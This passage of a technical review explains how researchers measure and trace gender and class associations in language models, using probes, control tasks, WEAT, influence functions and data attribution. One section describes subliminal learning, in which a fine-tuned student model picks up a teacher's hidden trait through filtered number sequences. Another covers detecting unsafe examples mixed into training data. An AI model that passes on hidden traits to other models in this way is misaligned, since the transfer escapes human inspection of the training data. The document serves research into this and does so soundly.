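Here z₁ is 1.64 if the auditor accepts false positives 5 percent of the time, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80 percent, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real signal. With a separation of 1 and 1,000 held-out texts, the threshold is 2.05 × 2.49/31.6, or about 0.16. If only 10 percent of the texts mentioned gender, the auditor would need about 2,600 texts to reach the same threshold. With fewer, the auditor should report that the test was too weak, not that the model is unbiased.

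The approximation becomes inaccurate for large separations. For s = 10 and 1,000 texts, it gives 0.016, but the full formula gives about 0.046 because greater separation doesn't help with texts that contain no marker.

Even these thresholds are optimistic because they assume the best possible probe. On synthetic data, where Hai and Li knew the true separation, trained probes needed a marked share 2 to 2.5 times higher. Auditors also risk more false positives if they repeat the test on five random splits of the same texts and treat the results as independent. The false positive rate then rises from 5 percent to between 22 and 37 percent.

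Measuring class associations probably takes a larger audit than measuring gender associations, because usually only a small share of outputs will indicate a person's class, and indirect cues such as a taste for tennis may only weakly distinguish rich people from poor people.

### Stereotypes in sentences without gendered words

The formula treats neutral sentences as if they contained no information about gender. Hai and Li tested this with 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, such as "The person works as a nurse". According to labour statistics, nine of the occupations are male-dominated, including carpenter and mechanic, and seven are female-dominated, including nurse and librarian. Hai and Li applied the probe trained only on the marked sentences to these neutral ones. It separated the female-dominated occupations from the male-dominated ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87, depending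 on the model. Qwen had the highest score.

Unlike the perfect scores, this result is evidence of an association between occupation and gender. The test sentences contain no gendered words, and the probe could not have learned the link from its training labels, because those paired every occupation equally with men and women. But the association may simply reflect the gender makeup of the workforce. The reported p-values (at most 0.000024) also overstate the evidence, because they treat the 160 sentences as independent when they cover only 16 occupations. If each occupation counts once, the AUC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Qwen's 0.87 would still be hard to explain by chance, but 0.69 would not.

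Such leakage also affects results on real text, where an unmarked sentence about a nurse is more likely to be about a woman. When Hai and Li made three-quarters of the neutral labels match the stereotype, the AUC no longer fell towards 0.5 as markers became rarer, but levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69.

*GRAP* (Seo, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) examined chat models' replies instead of their vectors. It used 1,000 pairs of prompts that gave the same instruction and differed only in the user's name and gender. It hid these markers by having a judge model score each reply on ten qualities without seeing the prompt. A linear classifier could tell from the ten scores whether the user was a woman or a man, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 for four recent models. Replies to women scored higher on warmth and care, and replies to men scored higher on competence and agency. The judge may still have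 seen some markers, because a reply can greet the user by name.

### Probes that memorise the labels

Hai and Li also trained a probe directly on the neutral sentences to predict whether an occupation was male- or female-dominated. It scored 1.000 in every model, and they concluded that the models fully encode occupational stereotypes. A simpler explanation is that the probe memorised the answer for each of the 16 occupations. The sentences combined these occupations with five sentence patterns, and the split between training and testing kept each combination together but not each occupation, so "nurse" could appear in one pattern during training and in another during testing.

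Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it fixed, and trained the same probes again on these meaningless labels. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

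| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the linear probe was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may therefore be more accurate only because its vectors make individual words easier to recognise.

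Hewitt and Liang recommend choosing probes that score well on the real task and badly on the control. For the 16 occupations, researchers could label each one by coin toss and retrain the probe. If the AUC stayed near 1.000, the original result would be weak evidence about stereotypes. They could also keep all sentences about an occupation together, in either the training set or the test set.

Others have questioned the random-label control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe was 74 percent accurate on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. It suggests that the representation may itself contain what the control task requires. A vector that identifies the word "nurse" is enough to look up whatever label "nurse" has, so the accuracy doesn't come entirely from the probe. *Information-Theoretic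 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Memorised labels need a long message, so the measure penalises memorising without a separate control.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is taking. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes could have succeeded just by detecting how far a model had got in its written reasoning, so the control task gave each position in the reasoning its own random label.

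### Information the model does not use

A selective probe can still detect something that plays no part in the model's output, which researchers often overlook. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) studied whether step-by-step reasoning reduces gender bias. They trained probes to predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would choose a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one or "unknown". Most of the probes did well, and the researchers concluded that gender bias remains embedded in the representations. But a model computes its answer from those vectors, so they should predict the answer whether or not gender influences it. The researchers also had to discard some probes for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model because the model answered "unknown" 99.89 percent of the time on one test, so a probe could be almost perfectly accurate by always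 predicting "unknown".

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers usually remove that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts individual words in a sentence. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from BERT's vectors, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. Because deleting any directions can do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

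| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words no worse without this information. Across the six properties in the study, none of which was gender or class, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. But six is a small sample, and the phrase result depends on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in the experiment above. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered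 it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

To test whether a model uses gender, many researchers delete only the one direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this fails. Suppose a model stores a person's gender twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the gender perfectly from the second. If the model's later steps use only the second number, its behaviour will not change, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it does not use gender. If they use the first, its behaviour will change even though the information is still there.

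Jiang found the same pattern in networks trained on artificial tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After one direction was deleted, refitted probes recovered their original accuracy, for example 1.000 both before and after. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, cut the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 percent, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. Researchers who delete a gender direction therefore need to retrain their probe before drawing any conclusion. The method covers only information that a linear probe can read. Whether gender can be deleted without deleting other information is a separate problem, studied in work on concept erasure.

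### From an internal score to behaviour

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) predict bias in programs that use word vectors. They trained vectors on Wikipedia and Twitter, then raised or lowered the bias in two ways. In the first, they removed some of the stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences, always less than 5 percent of the training text, and retrained the vectors. In the second, they left the text unchanged and moved words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. After each change, they measured the WEAT score and the bias of a program built on the vectors.

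Across hundreds of models, no relationship held in all conditions between a program's bias and the bias that WEAT measured in its word vectors. One program worked out whom a pronoun refers to in WinoBias sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". Its bias was the gap in performance between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences with the pronouns swapped. The other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish. The pronoun program's bias correlated moderately with WEAT when it used word2vec vectors, but not significantly when it used vectors from fastText, a related method that also uses parts of words. For English hate speech, one measure of bias correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had altered the vectors and negatively when they had altered the text.

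Katô and Miyao suspected a mismatch, because the WEAT lists concern careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias concerns specific occupations. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors and took WEAT's word lists from WinoBias. The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 with these lists but stayed between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original ones.

This supports WEAT only in part. Katô and Miyao also used the WinoBias words to decide which associations to strengthen or weaken, so the high correlation shows that both measures respond when those words' associations are changed. It does not show that WEAT can predict which of two ordinary models will behave worse. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program performed about 0.1 better on stereotypical sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. For hate speech, matching the lists barely helped, perhaps because a hateful word doesn't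 always make a tweet hateful. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a similar dependence on matching data in language models. An internal score correlated strongly with behaviour when the researchers measured both on the same dataset, but hardly at all (r² = 0.025) when they used different datasets.

The best evidence on class comes from Chilean surnames, some of which strongly suggest an elite background. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) asked eight recent models to divide 100 probability points among the types of school or university that a person with a given surname might have attended. This measures associations in the models' answers rather than in their vectors. Elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high-status institutions than common surnames did. They also received more than rare surnames in all eight models, so the models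 were not simply reacting to unusual names.

The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The applicants had identical qualifications but different surnames. In five models, an elite surname changed scores by reliably less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and none of the other models gave elite surnames a consistent advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but surnames had close to zero effect on its decisions.

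The correlation between association and decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63), but this is weak evidence because there were only eight models and nearly all the effects on decisions were close to zero, leaving little variation to predict. The applicants' files also contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main test gave explicit weights for each. A surname might matter more when a model has little other information. The study does show that a model can associate certain surnames with the upper class without favouring them in a well-specified decision.

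### Attributes that do not lie on a line

A linear probe can also miss information that is there. Suppose a model's vectors place poor people at −1 on some line, middle-class people at 0 and rich people at 1. These positions identify each person's class exactly, but a linear probe for "middle class" can only rank people from one end of the line to the other, so it places the middle class between the poor and the rich. If there are as many rich people as poor people, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

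Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, tested how often this matters. They trained linear probes and small neural networks to recognise identity groups in eight datasets, using vectors from eleven families of models. On average, the linear probes did very slightly better. The networks did better on tweets in African-American English and on Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments. Their advantage on Jigsaw carried over to other datasets, so they had not merely learned quirks in Jigsaw's labels. Jigsaw has 10 to 20 times as many examples as the other two hate-speech datasets, and networks may need that much text to outperform linear probes. Linear probes scored almost perfectly on gender in biographies, but the labels came from pronouns, so that result has the same weakness as Hai and Li's perfect scores.

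Hai and Li compared a linear probe with a small network in 72 combinations of model, attribute and marked share. The network scored more than 0.005 higher in only four of them. This supports starting with a linear probe and trying a more complex one if it does badly. But complex probes are better at memorising, so a higher score from a network needs a control task before it counts as evidence of a nonlinear representation. A linear probe usually seems to be enough for gender, which has two common labels. Class has more than two levels and several components, so there is less reason to assume a linear probe is enough for it.

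### Why a probe cannot identify the source

A probe can't show which texts the association came from, even if it passes all of these checks: it detects gender in sentences without gendered words, it can't have memorised the labels, and removing what it detects changes the model's behaviour.

In the invented co-occurrence table, "nurse" appeared 40 times near "she". Those 40 uses could come from hospital newsletters in one corpus and romance novels in another. If the totals matched for every word, the two corpora would produce identical count vectors, and therefore identical directions, WEAT scores and AUCs. A probe receives only the vectors and the researcher's labels, so it cannot recover a difference that the vectors do not contain.

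Two neural networks trained on different corpora will rarely have identical vectors, but a probe reduces those vectors to a direction and a score, which can easily match across the two networks. Hai and Li's probes scored 1.000 on both BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2, which was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A score can also change without any change to the training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues could shift a WEAT score either by removing sentences from the training text or by editing the finished vectors, and no one could have told from the new score alone which method they had used.

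The words at either end of a gender direction may hint at which training data it came from. If the words at the female end include "ward" and "maternity", medical writing is a plausible source. But medical writing is spread across millions of documents, and novels set in hospitals use the same words.

Probes and directions can add to the evidence about where a model's associations come from when researchers know what each model was trained on, as Kozlowski and colleagues did when they compared books with sociology articles.

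## Tracing a gender association to individual documents

The most direct way to find out which texts produced an association is to remove a text, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every article in a newspaper archive would take more than a million training runs. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for estimating the effect of each removal without retraining, and checks the estimates by retraining on selected cases.

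### What one document contributes

Brunet and colleagues define the differential bias of a document p as

Δ_p B = B(w) − B(w̃)

where B is any bias score, w is the set of word vectors trained on the whole corpus, and w̃ is the set trained without p. If the score is 1.140 with an article and 1.135 without it, the article's differential bias is 0.005. A positive value means that the article strengthens the association, and a negative value means that it weakens it.

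For B, they used the effect size of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), with eight science, eight arts, eight male and eight female words. For comparison, they ran a harmless test, which measures how musical instruments and weapons are associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. Neither test concerned class. The definition works for any score computed from word vectors, so researchers could also apply it to an affluence axis.

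They trained GloVe vectors on two corpora:

| | Simple English Wikipedia | New York Times, 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Tokens | 17 million | 976 million |
| Numbers per vector | 75 | 200 |
| Science/arts effect size | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| Standard deviation between training runs | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The last row gives the variation due to the random seed, which is too large for retraining to measure the effect of one article, even if computing time were no obstacle. The largest effect that Brunet and colleagues estimated for any Times article was 0.006, which is about half a percent of the score and a twentieth of the standard deviation between runs.

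### How influence functions work

The estimates come from influence functions, a technique statisticians developed in the 1970s. Training searches for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss (a measure of how badly the model fits the data) over n examples. Each example has a gradient, the slope of its loss with respect to each weight. At the minimum these gradients sum to zero, because otherwise a small change to the weights would reduce the average loss.

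Removing example z upsets this balance by exactly the gradient that z contributed. The weights have to move until the remaining gradients cancel again, and the distance depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. The matrix that holds the curvature for every pair of weights is the Hessian, H. The estimated new weights are

θ̃ ≈ θ* + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

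where ∇L(z, θ*) is the gradient of the removed example.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight and fits it to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the squared error, which gives their mean, 4. The gradient of the error on 10 is 2 × (4 − 10), or −12, and the curvature is 2. The formula predicts that removing 10 will shift the weight by −12/(4 × 2), or −1.5, to 2.5. The correct new value is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The predicted shift is too small because the removed number was a quarter of the data. With a thousand numbers, it would be only 0.1 percent too small, so influence functions are best suited to removing a small part of a large corpus.

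### Why the calculation is feasible for GloVe

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. GloVe gives each word two vectors and two offsets, so a model with the Times vocabulary of 213,687 words has 86 million weights. Its Hessian has more than seven quadrillion entries, too many for any computer to invert directly.

The way GloVe learns offers a shortcut. It fits the logarithms of co-occurrence counts by minimising

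J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ is how often word j appears near word i, wᵢ is the vector that researchers later use for word i, uⱼ is a second vector for word j in its role as a neighbour, b and c are the offsets, and f gives less weight to rare pairs. When estimating the effect of a removal, Brunet and colleagues treat u, b and c as constants. The best vector for "physics" then depends only on the counts in its own row, and changing it has no effect on the best vector for "poetry". The huge Hessian splits into one block of 200 × 200 numbers per word, and a computer can solve each block separately:

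w̃ᵢ ≈ wᵢ − (1/V) Hᵢ⁻¹ [∇L(X̃ᵢ) − ∇L(Xᵢ)]

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and X̃ᵢ is the row of counts for word i after subtracting the document's own counts.

For each document, the program subtracts that document's counts, updates the vectors of any test words in it, and recalculates the score. Only the vectors of the 32 words in the science/arts test need updating, so the program can process the whole archive.

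Because of this shortcut, an article that contains none of the 32 words has an estimated differential bias of exactly zero. In real training, such an article could still affect the score by changing the neighbour vector for a word like "telescope", which helps to determine the vector for "physics".

### How well the estimates matched retraining

Because single articles have such small effects, Brunet and colleagues checked their estimates on groups of articles. They removed the 10 to 1,000 Wikipedia articles, or the 100 to 10,000 Times articles, with the largest estimated effects in each direction, and trained five new sets of vectors after each removal. The estimated and actual scores had an r² (squared correlation) of at least 0.985 in both corpora and on both tests.

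Each r² is calculated from only ten sets of articles from the two extremes, and the wide gap between those extremes makes a high correlation easier to reach. A high correlation also doesn't confirm the ranking of individual articles. A comparison with random removals shows more convincingly that the chosen documents contribute to the score. Removing the chosen sets changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets, which is about what chance alone would produce.

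A simpler method would be to run WEAT on the corpus's table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), with negative values set to zero, and look for the documents that change that score most. Here are the changes in the science/arts score on Wikipedia after removing the articles that each method picked as strengthening it most:

| Articles removed | Picked by influence function | Picked by co-occurrence |
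|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | −4% |
| 30 | −57% | −23% |
| 100 | −147% | −50% |
| 300 | −187% | −67% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means that the association reversed, so that science words leaned female relative to arts words. Removing 1,000 articles from the Times archive, or 0.07 percent of it, reversed the association.

When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 Times articles that most strengthened the association in GloVe, the association also weakened in a different program, word2vec, where the score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The word2vec vectors solved analogies about as well as before, so the removal had not damaged them in general.

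### The source of the association or a weakness of the test

Most of the 50 most influential Times articles affected the link between men and science in the way a reader would expect. The one that strengthened it most was an obituary, "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory". Another that strengthened it listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" was among those that weakened it most. A few articles had the opposite of the expected effect. One events guide strengthened the link even though it mentioned an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group.

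Some of the most influential articles contained some of the test's male or female words but only synonyms of its science or arts words. They could still influence the result because GloVe, like word2vec, gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. A search for articles in which the test words occur together would miss these articles, which probably explains part of the influence function's advantage over co-occurrence.

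The other, more damaging complication is that many of the influential articles contain either "astronomy", the rarest of the eight science words in the Times, or "hers", the rarest of the eight female words. Thirteen of the 50 headlines contain "astronomy", "astronomer" or "astronomers". Brunet and colleagues, who noticed this pattern, also found that the rarer a test word was, the more its position shifted when they removed articles (r² = 0.83 with the logarithm of its frequency). A few articles can noticeably change the vector GloVe learns for a rare word, but they hardly affect the vector for "she".

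WEAT nevertheless gives every word on a list the same weight. If the cosine between "hers" and the science words rises by 0.4, the average for the eight-word female list rises by 0.05, even if the other seven cosines don't change. Changing the vectors of the rarest words on the lists is therefore an efficient way to change the score, and a method that looks for the most influential articles will find those that change these vectors.

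The method found the source of the score, which may not be the source of the association. Removing 1,000 articles left more than 1.4 million in the archive, presumably including many other profiles of male scientists, so the language of the Times probably still linked science with men. A good check would be to measure the association again with words that weren't used to choose the articles, such as "biology" and "mother". Brunet and colleagues confirmed the change with a second measure, the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but they built that direction from the same male and female words and applied it to the same science and arts words. The word2vec result has the same limitation.

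*A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (McGovern, 2021) used the same estimates to give biased documents less weight instead of removing them. This lowered the science/arts score on Wikipedia from 0.577 to 0.461. McGovern acknowledges that the correction is specific to the chosen test and has to be repeated for each set of word lists. The starting scores differ greatly from those of Brunet and colleagues, although both studies list the same corpus size and nearly the same settings. McGovern's science/arts score was 0.577, compared with 0.957 in the earlier study, and the instruments/weapons score was 1.04, compared with 0.108. McGovern gives no reason for the difference, which is too large to be explained by the variation between seeds that Brunet and colleagues measured.

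### Influence functions in transformers

The shortcut for GloVe doesn't work for transformers, because every prediction depends on weights in all the layers. The theory also fits transformers less well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains that the formula assumes training reaches a single best set of weights. A large network has many equally good sets, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the network reaches any of them, so the gradients don't cancel out.

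Researchers can still compute a usable number by adding a small correction to an approximate Hessian. The result estimates how the finished model would change if training put slightly more emphasis on a document while keeping the model's weights and other predictions close to where they are. It no longer predicts the effect of retraining the model from scratch without that document. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against the change to the finished model, not against retraining.

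For a language model, the influence of a training text z on a query q is

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The query q might be "The nurse said that she". The gradients for q and z each describe how the weights would have to change to make that text more or less likely. If the two gradients point the same way after H⁻¹ corrects for curvature, training on z also makes q more likely. Grosse and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC to approximate H layer by layer in models with up to 52 billion weights.

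They found that a training text had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the start of the query came before phrases related to its ending. If this holds for pronouns, "The nurse said she was tired" would teach a model to continue "nurse" with "she", but "She trained as a nurse" would have much less of this effect. Co-occurrence counts that use a window on both sides of a word treat the two sentences alike.

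### Removing a property and trying to find it again

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the pretraining texts from which a transformer learned a property. They chose a property and removed from the corpus every sentence that had it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remaining sentences, to confirm that the first model had learned the property from the removed sentences. Finally, they computed influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

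The models were versions of GPT-2, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four points of English grammar and many facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. None was a stereotype, and the closest to gender was the choice between "himself" and "herself" in sentences like "The boy hurt himself", which depends on the person's actual gender.

Removing the sentences worked well for grammar. For words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation, the largest model chose the correct sentence 86 percent of the time after training on the full corpus and 54 percent after training on the reduced one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Facts were harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues took out every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, and often those that mentioned only one, but accuracy fell only from 18.8 to 15.1 percent, and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent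 for a model trained on Wikipedia.

They then searched for the removed sentences using only questions that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. They ranked each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. For comparison, they used BM25, a standard keyword search that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the share of the top ten that came from the removed set:

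| Property | Example | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | up to 86% | lower |
| word order in questions | Which girls ran? | up to 51% | about the same |
| words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | up to 51% | lower |
| reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | up to 30% | 100% |
| facts, mixed public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | up to 35% | lower |
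| facts, Wikipedia | the same | up to 26% | lower |

The three influence methods differ in how they approximate the Hessian, the curvature of the loss. K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammar tests, and TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the gradients, did best on facts. GradSim, which ignores curvature and only compares gradients, was the weakest.

The pronoun comparison favours keyword search, so the poor result for influence functions is not clear evidence that they failed. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" differ in one word, so a keyword search that compares them only has to find sentences with "himself", which are the ones Sindlinger and colleagues had removed. Influence functions also gave high scores to sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which count as misses even though they teach a model that "boy" goes with male pronouns.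 Similarly, in the test on facts, only 19 percent of the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked as most influential mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66 percent mentioned just one.

For pronouns and words that need a negation, the method also needed the incorrect sentence as a contrast, because measuring influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably find the right texts. Someone tracing the link between nurses and women should therefore compare "The nurse said that she" with "The nurse said that he". Otherwise, the search may return texts about nurses in general.

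### Keyword search and other rivals

In *DATE-LM* (2025), Jiao, Pan and colleagues compared influence functions with methods that need less computation on several practical tasks, and no method was best on all of them. In one task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples, such as toxic chats, into 10,000 harmless ones, trained models on the mixture, and used each method to rank the examples. A perfect ranking scores 1. With a Llama model of 1 billion weights, the best gradient method scored 0.695 and a simple comparison of the model's representations scored 0.759. WildGuard, a classifier for harmful content that doesn't use the trained model, scored 0.827.

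Jiao and colleagues then added examples in which an assistant politely refuses an unsafe request. WildGuard barely changed, at 0.817, but the gradient method fell to 0.481 and the comparison of representations to 0.597, because both misclassified many refusals as unsafe. The same problem could arise with stereotypes, because an article that criticises the idea that nurses are women shares much of its vocabulary with one that takes the idea for granted.

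Another task tested how well the methods could find the training texts behind a fact. Keyword search had often done best in earlier comparisons, where the right texts shared many words with the query. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the training texts, for example "Microsoft" with "Google". In the same Llama model, keyword search then put only 24 percent of the right texts in its top 50, compared with 58 percent for the best gradient method. Keyword search can therefore compete with gradient methods when the texts responsible for an association use the query's own words. Brunet and colleagues' articles with synonyms suggest that the texts behind gender associations don't always use those words.

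The choice of method also affects which texts appear responsible. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately well on how to rank the training texts. Methods that used different kinds (gradients, internal states, separate embedding models or shared words) agreed little, and the level of agreement varied by task. Researchers would need to check a list of the documents behind a stereotype by retraining before relying on it.

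### When no particular document is responsible

Sindlinger and colleagues say their test requires a filter that can separate texts with the property from texts without it. Particular examples must also carry the property, so that it doesn't arise only from many texts in combination. They chose grammar rules that depend on a few specific words because these seemed likely to meet both requirements.

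A gender stereotype may not be traceable to individual documents. A filter can easily find sentences in which "she" refers to a nurse, but the model may also learn the link from words that appear near both "nurse" and "woman", in sentences that don't contain the stereotype. The results for facts show how much a model can learn indirectly, since it kept most of its accuracy after every sentence that stated the fact was removed. Class associations are even harder to trace because pronouns don't indicate class, so a filter can't use them to find the relevant sentences.

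Even if every relevant text stated the stereotype outright, there could be so many that no single one had much effect. Grosse and colleagues studied a model with 22 billion weights and found that the most influential 1 percent of the training sequences they scanned accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Their sequences were 512 tokens long, so 1 percent of a trillion-token corpus would be about 20 million sequences. They concluded that the model had learned to produce the outputs they studied from many texts together. The queries covered facts, code and role-play, and there is no obvious reason why a common stereotype would depend on fewer texts.

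In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects tracing by teaching a Qwen model invented facts and varying the number of documents that stated each one. An influence method called TRAK found about 90 percent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10 percent when it appeared in 50. The share found by EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Keyword search still worked well, but the facts were about functions with made-up names, which were easy to search for.

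Part of the problem has a mathematical cause that researchers can correct. If a model gives the next word a probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, which shrinks as the model learns to predict that word. For a model that already gives "she" a probability of 0.95 after "The nurse said that", this factor is 0.05, so texts that confirm the stereotype, including those the model learned it from, produce very little gradient. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss based on log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which removes the factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, these changes raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

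Even with better retrieval, removing a few documents has little effect when many others contain the same association. A more promising experiment is to edit all the relevant texts, for example by changing their pronouns, and retrain the model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Searching by content assumes that the texts responsible for an association have content related to it. A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), shows that this isn't always so. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student sometimes expressed a preference for cats too, although it had never seen the teacher's instruction. They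 called this subliminal learning.

No keyword search or human reader could find the source of the student's preference, because the training data doesn't mention cats. Schrodi and colleagues (cited by Nief and colleagues) traced the effect to the positions where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. When they left these positions out of training, the effect disappeared. An influence function might do better than a keyword search, because it compares gradients instead of words.

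Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a limited set of added weights, but only if that set was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 50.4 percent of the time with the system prompt from its fine-tuning, 12.9 percent with an empty one, and 8.9 percent before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether LoRA also explains those results.

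Models are pretrained mostly on text written by people, so subliminal learning is an unlikely origin for the associations they learn at that stage. It could matter more when developers fine-tune one model on another's output. These experiments mostly tested favourite animals, and sometimes trees and bands, so they don't show whether a gender or class association can spread in the same way.

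## Changing the pronouns in the training text and retraining

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that OLMo's gender scores for jobs match the share of women in passages about those jobs in its training text. But a passage that calls a nurse "she" often contains other clues to gender, such as a first name or a mention of a husband, and a model could learn the same link from any of them. *How far can bias go?* (2024) has the same limitation because it compared gender associations in OLMo 7B's pretraining text with the model's outputs, without retraining the model.

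Researchers can test whether pronouns contribute to an association by changing only the pronouns in the training text and retraining the model. If the association shifts by more than it does between two runs on the original text, the pronouns helped to cause it. Retraining measures this effect, while influence functions only estimate it. Comparing models trained on different data mixtures is less conclusive because, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pythia*, two corpora differ in many ways at once. They also cite a suggestion that even the order of the texts can affect bias.

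### WinoBias and the first swapped training sets

Most of these experiments measure bias with WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built to test programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. It has 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations. Here is one pair:

- The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients.
- The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients.

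The pronoun refers to the physician in both sentences. The first is pro-stereotypical, because only 38 percent of physicians in US labour statistics were women, and the second is anti-stereotypical. The bias score is the gap in performance between the two kinds of sentence. Some sentences are easier because the grammar determines what the pronoun refers to, as in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient".

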